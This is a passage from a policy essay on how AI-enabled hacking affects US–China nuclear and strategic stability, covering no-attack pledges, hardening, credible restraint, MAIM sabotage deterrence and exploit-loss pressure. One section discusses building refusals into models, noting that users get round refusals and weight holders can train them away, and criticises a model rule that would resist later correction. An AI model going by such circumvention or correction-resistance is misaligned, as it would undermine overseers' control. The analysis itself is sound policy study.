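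This reply assumes that leaders want to keep the promise. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had already ended its own programme. An unverifiable pledge can therefore disarm only the side that keeps it, which is a serious objection when cheating could let one country disable another's second-strike capability. The risk of secret cheating is also one of several reasons why rivals find promises hard to believe when power is shifting.

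States can partly check compliance with a no-attack pledge by searching their own networks. If each intrusion had a 30% chance of being detected, independently of the others, a rival that made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once, but a single intrusion would have a 70% chance of going unnoticed. The pledge could therefore discourage the routine spying that makes crises dangerous, but a state planning a first strike could prepare one well-hidden intrusion and reasonably hope to avoid detection.

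On balance the pledge is worth making, mostly because it could prevent wars that nobody wants. It would do much less to stop a leader that had decided to attack, and a government that relied on it and neglected its own defences would be worse off.

### Hardening instead

A state can also make its NC3 harder to attack, which doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Better defences work against terrorists and third countries as well as the rival, and they help with ordinary faults like the one in 2010.

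Some of the most useful measures are changes to procedures, equipment and forces rather than searches for software flaws. A state can require that two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, both show an attack before anyone treats it as real. If hackers had an independent 10% chance of fooling each sensor, they would have only a 1% chance of fooling both. A state can also keep simple backup radios that don't share software with the main network. And it can choose forces that don't have to launch before the first warhead lands, so that its leaders have time to wait and less need to rely on computer warnings.

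Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce entanglement too, and make the terms of a pledge easier to write. But it is expensive, since a country would need two sets of satellites or communication links instead of one. Armed forces may also like the ambiguity of shared networks. If China thinks that attacking an American satellite might start a nuclear war, it has a reason to leave the satellite alone. The United States would lose that protection for any satellite it declared purely conventional.

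Hardening is also slow, partly for the same reasons as patching, and new components bring their own flaws. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) compares the effort to modernise American NC3 in the age of AI to a climb. If a new model opens a window of advantage within weeks, neither country will have rebuilt its warning network before the window closes. But the two presidents could announce a pledge and order their hacking units to comply in a single day.

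If governments had to choose, they should put most of the money into hardening, because it still works when the other side is lying. But a pledge costs very little, and each measure makes the other more effective. Better monitoring raises the chance of catching a violation, and fewer routine intrusions leave defenders with fewer alarms to investigate. A state could also start by hardening the parts that the pledge protects least, such as the dual-use relays and the power supplies outside the bunker.

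## Making a promise of restraint believable

A pledge to leave nuclear command alone covers only one way of using an AI lead. Patell and Guest study a much broader promise, that the United States would not use AI to threaten another country's survival even if it easily could. They call this *restraint*, and the conduct it rules out *trampling*. The United States could keep this promise without slowing down, repairing anyone's software or giving its models away, but its rivals would have to believe it.

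Patell and Guest argue that the United States would make this promise for its own benefit, because a preventive war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. That is their reply to an American critic who might call the promise a concession to an adversary. They add that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

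The government would have to make the promise, although private companies build the models. Rivals may not see much difference between the government and the companies. After Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### How a growing lead weakens a promise

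A state has reason to keep a promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose a state loses 200 whenever other countries punish a breach, and they manage to do so half the time. The average loss is 100, so the prospect of punishment deters only breaches that would gain the state less than 100. That is enough to protect, for example, a trade agreement that the state could gain 60 by breaking.

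With a decisive lead, overpowering a rival might be worth 500, and the remaining countries might have only a 10% chance of punishing the winner. The expected penalty for breaking the promise falls to 20, and the full penalty would have to exceed 5,000 to deter the leader. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. The penalty may also matter less to a richer state. Losing $100 billion would hurt the United States today, but might be trivial after AI had multiplied its economy.

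Their *type shift problem* is that intentions change. Most theories of signalling give each state a fixed "type", such as peaceful or aggressive. But elections replace leaders, and a leader who never thought about dominating the world may start to when it becomes possible. Patell and Guest work out how much of this a rival can tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c what a war now would cost the rival, and V what being overpowered would cost it. The rival should hold back only if

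p ≤ c / V.

In the earlier illustration, c was 70 and V was 100, so the laggard would tolerate a 70% chance, or 40% if it could choose sabotage instead of war. A rival that saw a 10% chance each year of an aggressive government taking over in Washington would expect the cumulative chance to pass 40% in the fifth year and 70% in the twelfth, even if it believed the current president was sincere.

### Which costs make a promise believable

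Patell and Guest sort the costs a state could accept into four classes, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Class | When the state pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies would remember | Deters it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making models obey rules | None |
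| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The yearly upkeep of a joint monitoring office | None |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third country | Deters it if the deposit exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs fail to make a promise of restraint believable, which is surprising because they often work for threats. Mobilising an army in a crisis makes a threat more believable because a government that was bluffing might not be willing to spend the money. But a state that is bluffing about restraint has the most to gain from being believed. Suppose the leader would lose 100 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 150 by using its advantage later. A restrained leader would spend up to 100 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 250, because it would also get the 150. An aggressive leader would therefore match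 any amount that a restrained one would spend, and spending 180 would be evidence of bad intentions. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands works better because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its word. Such a promise doesn't reveal which kind of government made it, because both kinds would make it. But if the penalty were large enough, both would keep it. That satisfies the rival, which cares about what the leading state does rather than why.

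The difficulty is finding a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing later deals, but a state that dominated everyone would need fewer deals. Some costs would remain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that even a state that was almost certain to win could lose trade and divert resources from its own growth, and perhaps lose some cities if a few enemy warheads survived. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.)

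A promise is also more believable from a state with a record of restraint. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so this is weak evidence about how Washington would treat China, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to ignore it. They would also compare the promise with what the United States is building. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, citing Golden Dome, the American plan for much stronger missile defences, as one example.

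A *foreclosure guarantee* goes further than any penalty, because it makes trampling very difficult or impossible. The leader might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or systems that have them but refuse to use them against another country, no matter who gives the order. If a rival could be certain of this guarantee, it wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

Disbanding a hacking unit, mentioned earlier as a possible costly signal, works mostly in this way. It reassures the rival because the leader can't attack until it has trained another unit. If training took 18 months and the leader's advantage lasted nine, the guarantee would outlast the advantage, unless AI agents could do the unit's work. The money lost is a sunk cost, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

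### Measures a government could start now

Diplomacy is the easiest measure and the weakest, because an aggressive government would give the same assurances as a restrained one. Regular talks still let the leader find out whether its rival believes the promise, which it might otherwise learn only when the rival attacked. They also help with the type shift problem, since each new government can renew the promise, and a refusal to renew gives some warning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay also by Delaney, suggests that AI might one day make lie detection good enough to show that leaders intend to honour their treaties. This would expose a leader who was lying, but it wouldn't show what an untested successor intended.

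Patell and Guest would also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter. The government could require a public process for changing the clause, limit access to any model without it, and audit how officials used such models. Officials could still get round the rule, but they would need more people and paperwork, and it would be more embarrassing if they were found out.

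Delaney describes a stronger version, in which an American model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, but users often find ways around a model's refusals. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also cheaply train the refusals away, so a rival would have to check every copy in use as well as the original. The rival would also need to be confident that no secret model existed, perhaps by tracking most of the large data centres in the United States.

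A request may also give no sign of what the work is for. An officer could ask a model to find flaws in control software, and nothing in the code might show that it runs in a Chinese command bunker. Similarly, in research, a model that refuses to design a weapon may still invent the material or engine that makes the weapon possible. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also prohibit a great deal of useful science.

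The requirement about successors is the most troubling part. Developers want to be able to correct a model that turns out to have bad goals, and this rule would deliberately make one of its goals permanent. The same technique could also make a bad principle permanent. Delaney doubts that Washington would agree to bind itself so strictly, and it would have good reasons to refuse this design. The weaker version is worth having, but mainly because it would make it harder for officials to act in haste.

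Another approach is to build the limits into the chips that run the models. Researchers have proposed hardware that would enforce rules about what a system can do, but they think it may take several years to develop.

Control by Congress would affect the decision to attack more directly. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, nuclear or not. More people could then object, and a president who ignored them would suffer more political damage.

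The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI agents on a rival's networks might take only a few hours and involve no soldiers, so similar wording might not cover it. The president could also carry out the attack as a covert action. The law normally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees beforehand, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed number of days.

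Consultation also conflicts with surprise. Because an open debate would warn the target, it would reassure a rival, but no president planning a first strike would hold one. A secret briefing would keep the surprise, but the rival would never see the briefing. A law requiring secret approval from a larger group of lawmakers seems the most realistic compromise, although it would reassure Beijing less than a public vote would.

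Secret weapons programmes raise a similar problem. The Pentagon can restrict its most sensitive projects so tightly that only a handful of people in Congress hear some of the details. Patell and Guest suggest barring this level of secrecy for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest that the Pentagon state that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. However, they warn that new rules of this kind might alarm the rival they are meant to calm, because the rival could infer that such weapons are close.

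### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Three more ambitious mechanisms would depend less on American officials behaving well. Patell and Guest call all three speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

An *escrow* is an arrangement in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Computing hardware suits this purpose better than money. The leader would eventually want its money back, and could attack the day after getting it, but it could go on using hardware over the network while someone else held it. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and leave them there indefinitely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

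The deposit would have to be worth more to the leading state than what it could gain by attacking. Chips that seem valuable now might be worth little to a state that had used AI to build far more of them. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even depositing prized historical artefacts, which growth would not make more common. An aggressive leading state might also take its property back by force. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leading state would have to strike both the host and its main target at once, which is harder than striking one country.

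Choosing the host country would also be difficult. A country that Washington trusted with the chips might not dare to seize them, and one willing to seize them might also try to steal the models running on them.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, defensive weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack, for example, would be useless for a first strike. Active shields would reassure a rival only if it could inspect them and know that nobody could remove the limits later. They would also have to make up a large share of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with its other weapons.

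The hardest part is deciding what counts as an attack. The leader might fool its own weapons into detecting a false attack so that it could strike first. The rival might stop those weapons from detecting a real attack, leaving the leader defenceless. Each government would also push for tests it secretly knew how to beat. Simple limits, such as on where a weapon can operate, are harder to cheat because a weapon can check its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

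Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that switches off when it enters the rival's airspace. Such a missile couldn't retaliate either, so the idea suits interceptors better than the weapons that a second strike depends on. Interceptors can still help an attacker, though, by stopping the few missiles that survive its strike. The idea also has no obvious equivalent in hacking, because an exploit works the same way whoever attacks first.

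The last device, *automatic degradation*, would destroy or lock some of the leader's assets if the leader struck first. For example, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest say China may already have a manual version, because the hackers known as Volt Typhoon have broken into American infrastructure.

An automatic penalty would work even if nobody dared to punish a superpower. But a rival that could fake the evidence of an American first strike could make the United States disarm itself. The mechanism could also go off by mistake, and if the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be almost 10% over ten years. The United States could limit the damage by locking the assets for some months instead of destroying them, or by letting somebody cancel the penalty, but either change would make the penalty less of a deterrent to a leader who intends to attack.

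The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned as designed. But the penalty still depended on other governments to enforce it, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

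### When the lead is short and the rival is unsure

Most of these devices look weak against a state that is certain to dominate the world permanently. A state with a lead of some months is much easier to restrain, because it gains less by using its lead and has to live with other countries' anger once they catch up. Suppose the gain is 80 instead of 500, and others have a 70% chance of imposing the penalty of 200. The expected penalty is then 140, which is more than the gain, so the leader keeps its promise.

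A short lead does add one temptation, because the leader may fear what will happen when the lead ends. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must then exceed the gain plus the loss the leader expects from waiting. With the loss of 20 used earlier, the sum is 100, which is still below 140.

A change of government is also less of a risk when the advantage is short. A 10% yearly chance that an aggressive government takes over comes to about 8% over nine months, although an election during those months could make it much higher. Escrow becomes easier to design too, because the leader's chips need to stay abroad only until the rival's models catch up. By then the leader has lost the advantage that made an attack tempting. But a leader that stays ahead can gain one short-lived advantage after another, so the two sides would need a standing arrangement rather than a single deposit.

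The rival's doubts about whether the American lead will be decisive also help. Suppose the rival would turn to sabotage if it put the chance of being overpowered above 40%. If it is certain that the lead will be decisive, the promise has to lower its estimate of the chance that Washington would abuse the lead to 40%. If it sees only a 50% chance that the lead will be decisive, it can put the chance of abuse as high as 80% and still prefer to wait.

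However, making the promise could remove some of those doubts. A promise never to use an AI superweapon suggests that whoever makes it expects to have one. If the promise raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive lead from 50% to 80%, the rival could tolerate only a 50% chance of abuse, down from 80%. The United States could reduce this risk by making a general promise before any particular breakthrough, preferably together with China. It would have to start early anyway, because a nine-month window is probably too short for Congress to pass a law on war powers or for engineers to finish new kinds of chip.

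### Deterring the attempt instead

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja are the main opponents of relying on promises. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they argue that no state can trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, and that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The two sides disagree partly because they have different futures in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a lead so large that nobody could punish a broken promise.

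Threats of sabotage would deter states from seeking AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced this idea as *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance. Each side would watch the other's AI projects and explain which developments it considered intolerable. The clearest example is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. A state that saw its rival doing this might first interfere with the computers training the new model, and physically attack the data centres only if the rival carried on.

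Unlike nuclear deterrence, the threat of sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation after an attack. It deters states because their AI projects would fail, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think that current AI projects are easy targets, because their security is poor and the largest data centres produce too much heat to hide underground easily. They advise states not to protect the projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A data centre within a rival's reach resembles chips in escrow, except that the rival decides when the owner has forfeited them.

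The main objection, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names in its title, is that nobody can see clearly how close a rival is to the intolerable point. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recalls an earlier essay in which he and two RAND Corporation colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study ambiguous signs of progress, knowing that a late response might be useless, and might well start a war over a project that posed no threat. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence brought stability because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

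Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They expect worried states to attempt sabotage anyway, and think agreed warnings and inspections are better than improvised attacks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, since the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This is a fair point about deterring the leader, but a vague line doesn't help a state deciding whether to attack on incomplete evidence.

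The threat's credibility is also uncertain. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that still looks harmless. But they add that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it would delay American AI development by at least six months. This is the product of a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power, a 60% chance that it then acts and a 60% chance that Washington backs down.

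A more basic weakness of MAIM is that sabotage would probably come too late to counter a short lead in hacking. Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview to break into computers, so an outsider watching the project would have had no obvious point at which to intervene. Once the model existed, attacking the computers that trained it would not have removed the ability. A promise about how the leader will use a finished model at least applies while the lead lasts.

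Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate anyone. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience, which includes dispersing data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing the public for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, similarly favours surviving a rival's advances over winning the race or restricting its pace.

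Mazarr's pledge not to attack AI projects would fit well with Patell and Guest's promise of restraint. The leader would promise not to use its advantage against the laggard, and the laggard would promise not to sabotage the leader's data centres. If either side broke its promise, the other would no longer be bound by its own, which gives both promises some enforcement without a court or a third country. But the laggard's promise is worth something only while the laggard can still do damage. If the leader follows Mazarr's other advice and makes its data centres very hard to attack, the laggard will have less to offer and more reason to ask for a deposit.

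## When defence on one side makes a crisis worse

Data centres that are very hard to attack are one example of a wider problem. Whatever protects a state from attack also protects it from retaliation, so better defences can make it safer for that state to attack others. Robert Jervis gave an example in his 1978 article on offence and defence. According to Winston Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies once German fortifications could keep France out. By March 1939 Germany had taken Austria and the Czech lands, and France had not intervened, partly because of the fortifications.

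### How hardening at home can make a strike pay

In the earlier calculation, a strike was worth pG − (1 − p)R − C to the leader. Suppose the chance of disabling the rival's ability to retaliate (p) is 93%, the gain (G) is 10, the loss from retaliation if the strike fails (R) is 100, and the fixed cost (C) is 5. The strike is then worth 9.3 − 7 − 5 = −2.7, so the leader does not strike.

Now suppose the leader uses its best model to repair its own networks, reducing the damage it would suffer from retaliation from 100 to 40. The strike is now worth 9.3 − 2.8 − 5 = 1.5. Attacking has become the better choice, even though the leader's weapons are no better and its intentions haven't changed. If the rival also hardens its systems and p falls to 85%, the value of the strike drops to −2.5.

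| Who has hardened | p | R | Value of a strike to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93% | 100 | −2.7 |
| Only the leader | 93% | 40 | +1.5 |
| Both | 85% | 40 | −2.5 |
| Only the rival | 85% | 100 | −11.5 |

Hardening both sides' systems barely changes the leader's temptation to strike first, but it protects them from criminals and makes each side less afraid of being attacked first. If the only aim were to discourage the leader, the leader should repair its rival's systems and neglect its own, but no government will do that.

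The leader's defences also have to be very good before they make a strike worthwhile. With these figures, the loss from retaliation, R, must fall below about 61. Even with perfect defences, which would reduce R to zero, the leader would still need a 50% chance of success to cover the fixed cost.

The effect on a frightened laggard is harder to predict. In the earlier crisis example, a side lost 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so the laggard struck once it put the chance of an attack above 40%. If the leader hardens its systems, the laggard's first strike achieves less and it might lose 55 by striking, which raises the threshold to 55%. But the laggard can also see that the leader has less to fear from retaliation, so it may think an attack more likely. If its estimate rises from 20% to 50%, it still holds back, but if it rises to 60%, it strikes.

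The side that is behind would largely be guessing at its rival's strength. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that a rival's AI strength is harder to estimate than its ships or missiles, and that arms races encourage exaggeration. In the 1950s Americans feared a Soviet lead in bombers and then in missiles, but neither lead existed. Officials in Beijing may think the permanent advantage for defenders that Anthropic hopes for is much closer to reality than an American water company would.

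### Patches don't stop warheads

One-sided hardening matters much less if the expected retaliation is nuclear. Suppose 90 of the 100 points of loss would come from warheads and 10 from hackers. Perfect network security would reduce R to 90, and the strike would still lose 2 points. A rival has more reason to worry about better missile defences, such as the planned Golden Dome, because they would reduce the larger part of the loss.

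Network defences matter more if the leader is considering a limited attack, such as shutting down a rival's ports during a blockade, and expects hackers to retaliate. With G at 10, R at 20 and C at 5, the leader needs an 83% chance of success. If better defences cut R to 8, it needs only 72%.

China's means of retaliating in this way may include access it already has. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written after the May 2026 summit, describes state-affiliated hackers as still embedded in American critical infrastructure. Any American government would want to remove them, but Chinese planners may regard their access as a deterrent. If China loses that access while the United States keeps its own access to Chinese networks, China will have fewer ways to answer a limited attack without escalating.

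A limited attack may escalate, particularly if it hits a network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. So hardening only one side's systems could still contribute to a nuclear war by making a limited first attack seem low-risk.

### The missile defence debate

American and Soviet leaders argued about a similar problem in the 1960s, when both countries were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. A missile defence can be far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. If the other side attacks first with all its missiles, 900 get through, so the defence hardly helps. But if the side with the defence attacks first and destroys 880 missiles on the ground, only 120 are left to retaliate, and the defence stops all but 20 of them.

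At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit these systems. Krepon's *Robert S. McNamara, Arms Control Hero* quotes McNamara's warning that the United States would answer a Soviet defence by expanding its offensive forces. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the argument infuriated Kosygin, who thought it irresponsible and immoral to give up defensive weapons in favour of offensive ones.

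The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held a view similar to Kosygin's. They wanted a missile defence that might save 30 to 50 million American lives, and thought that building it would help show that the United States was not planning a first strike. Governments today would probably react similarly if told that securing their power grids could be destabilising.

The two governments eventually adopted McNamara's view. In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), they agreed that limiting missile defences would reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty let each keep two small defensive sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a field of missile silos.

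A similar treaty on network security would be unenforceable. Missile defences are large, and inspectors can tell permitted parts from forbidden ones. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that each side could still build early-warning radars, but only along its borders and facing outward, so that they couldn't help defend the interior. Satellite photographs can show which way a radar faces, but they can't show whether an electricity company has updated its substations.

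Such a treaty would also be harmful. An interceptor does nothing until somebody launches a missile, so a country gives up little in peacetime by not building one. But criminals attack hospitals and banks all the time, and a country that agreed to leave flaws in their software unrepaired would suffer even in peacetime. An AI lead of some months would also end long before a treaty could be negotiated. At Glassboro, President Johnson complained that nothing had happened in the three months since Kosygin had agreed to talks (Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*), and the missile-defence treaty took five more years.

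The most useful difference between missile defence and software security is that a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it, while an interceptor protects only its owner. The Cold War superpowers could keep the balance only by limiting defences on both sides. Governments today can instead improve the weaker side's defences, and updates to widely used software already do some of this. One-sided hardening is therefore mainly a problem when a rival relies on software it wrote itself or equipment it is slow to update.

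McNamara's prediction about how the other side would respond does apply here. A state whose exploits stop working can look for new ones, and better models make the search easier.

### Can a rival tell repair from attack?

Jervis was writing about the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. He thought the dilemma would almost disappear if states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Peaceful states could recognise each other, an aggressor would reveal itself by buying offensive weapons, and everyone could agree to ban those weapons.

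He counted a weapon as purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out but couldn't enter the enemy's territory. A fort qualifies, and so does a railway with a different gauge from the neighbouring country's, since an invader's trains can't use it. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

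Claude Mythos fails this test because it can exploit the flaws it finds as well as repair them. A rival therefore gets none of the benefits Jervis described. It can't infer peaceful intentions from American companies scanning code. It can't watch for the construction of a separate weapon, because none has to be built. And it can't ask for a ban on the offensive capability without also banning repairs.

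Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was one in which attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offence from defence, and he saw a substantial resemblance to Europe before 1914. Organisations that patch slowly are now close to that situation. Companies that patch quickly, such as Mozilla, are better off because they may have the advantage over attackers, even though attackers could also use their tools.

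The results of a scan are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the scanner itself. Published patches, second login steps and backup radios are almost purely defensive. A leader could therefore make its intentions clearer by publishing patches quickly and by keeping its intelligence agencies away from lists of unpatched flaws. Keeping the agencies away would be more convincing but much harder for a rival to check.

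Jervis considered hardening missile sites and warning systems purely defensive, because it doesn't make a first strike easier, but he considered protecting cities mainly offensive, because it frees a state from the fear of retaliation. Some arms controllers of the time therefore opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile silos.

The leader's calculation gives the same result. If a state hardens its nuclear command systems (NC3), it lowers the other side's chance of a successful strike but doesn't reduce the damage it would itself suffer from retaliation (R). This hardening should be calming even if only one side does it. If the state hardens its banks and factories, it does lower its own R. The two kinds of hardening overlap where a command bunker takes its electricity from the public grid, but the distinction is still a sensible place for a government to start.

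### How Chinese officials see Mythos

China's fears about Mythos first became known through anonymous officials. Before the September summit, OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* relayed a Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons. They also questioned why Anthropic wouldn't let China use them for ordinary purposes. The Next Web reported that China was preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Sanctions on Anthropic would be mostly symbolic because it doesn't operate in China.

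On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, stated the fear in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons (Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He thought this brought serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. But he didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he didn't discuss China's own hacking (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

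Chen had other reasons to emphasise the threat. He used the same article to criticise foreign export controls and closed AI models, and the first of his six risks was to China's political system. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must develop its own equivalent (OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*). His company would presumably benefit from this. McNamara would also have expected roughly this proposal, since a country that feels exposed tends to want more capability.

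It is unclear how widely Chinese officials share the alarm. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* has heard from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials consider Mythos just another cyber problem they can manage, while others seem shaken and want to talk about it.

In all these accounts, the worry is that Americans could use Mythos to attack. Chinese officials don't seem to have complained about American companies repairing their own networks, so the danger from one-sided hardening is still mostly theoretical. The complaint about access comes closest to this danger, because a government that can neither use nor inspect the model has to assume that the Americans may be securing their own systems while preparing to attack Chinese ones.

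In a crisis, that assumption would affect how officials interpreted an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who deeply distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Such an incident would look even more like the first step of a plan if it followed a widely publicised American effort to secure the power grid.

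### The pressure to use exploits before losing them

Large-scale patching creates a second danger because it disables exploits that a rival has been saving. If the rival expects to lose them soon, it may be tempted to use them while they still work.

A patch stops an exploit but may not remove a *foothold*, which is hidden access that an intruder already has. To remove a foothold, the system's owner has to search for the intruder, cancel stolen passwords and sometimes rebuild machines. AI can help with these tasks too, so a determined defensive campaign could threaten both exploits and footholds within a few months.

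The temptation can be added to the earlier formula. If waiting would cost a state L, it will attack when

p > (R + C − L) / (G + R).

Suppose a state is considering a limited cyberattack with G = 10, R = 10 and C = 2. Normally it would need a 60% chance of success to justify attacking. If a coming round of repairs will remove access worth 4, it needs only 40%. For a nuclear first strike with the same G, but with R = 100 and C = 5, the same loss of access lowers the threshold only from 95.5% to about 92%. The pressure to use exploits before they expire therefore mainly increases the risk of limited attacks.

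The speed of the repairs matters too. If the state expected to lose the same access evenly over a year instead of all at once, it would lose only about 0.3 by waiting another month, and the threshold would be 58%. A well-publicised national patching day would be the worst way to make the repairs, because the state would know in advance that it was about to lose its access all at once.

A good reply to this worry is that most hidden access exists for spying and its owner can replace it. An agency that uses its access to shut down a power station can no longer use that access to spy on the station. If the agency could replace three quarters of what it lost, L would fall from 4 to 1 and the threshold would be 55%, close to where it started. The 48 propositions that Lohn took from Jervis and two co-authors include some that support each side of this argument. One is that cyber capabilities are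 transitory, which creates the pressure. Others are that states can regenerate them rapidly and that attack is a lesser part of espionage, which would relieve it.

There is little evidence from actual operations. In the winter of 2023–24, the FBI removed malware that the Volt Typhoon hackers had installed on hundreds of American routers. The hackers tried to rebuild their network and did not respond by cutting off electricity. CSIS describes hackers still embedded in American infrastructure in 2026, which suggests that losing some access was tolerable. But the FBI acted in peacetime, when China had no reason to start a war over routers.

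Hackers do sometimes hurry, as another case shows. In early 2021 a group that the United States later linked to China's Ministry of State Security was secretly exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. In the last days before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, that group and others began breaking into thousands of servers. They may have learned that the patch was coming. They used the flaws to gain more hidden access rather than to damage anything, so even this rush was mostly about spying.

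The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that access can be hard to replace. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion. Russia had used up its initial technical resources, and its hackers turned to more opportunistic methods. A state that expects the same shortage has some reason to use its best exploits at the start of a war. But Russia had already decided to invade, so the case doesn't show that the fear of losing exploits can start a war.

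AI will probably weaken the pressure on a state with good models of its own, because AI agents could find new flaws and do much of the work of skilled hackers. The pressure would remain strongest for a lagging state whose old exploits are disappearing and whose models can't yet find replacements. China could be in that position during an American lead.

Just Security also notes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people controlled the operations and could call them off. Overall, the fear of losing exploits seems unlikely to start a conflict in quiet times. It is more worrying in a crisis, when a government already thinks war is likely and learns that its opponent has begun searching every power company for intruders.

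### Which measure should come first?

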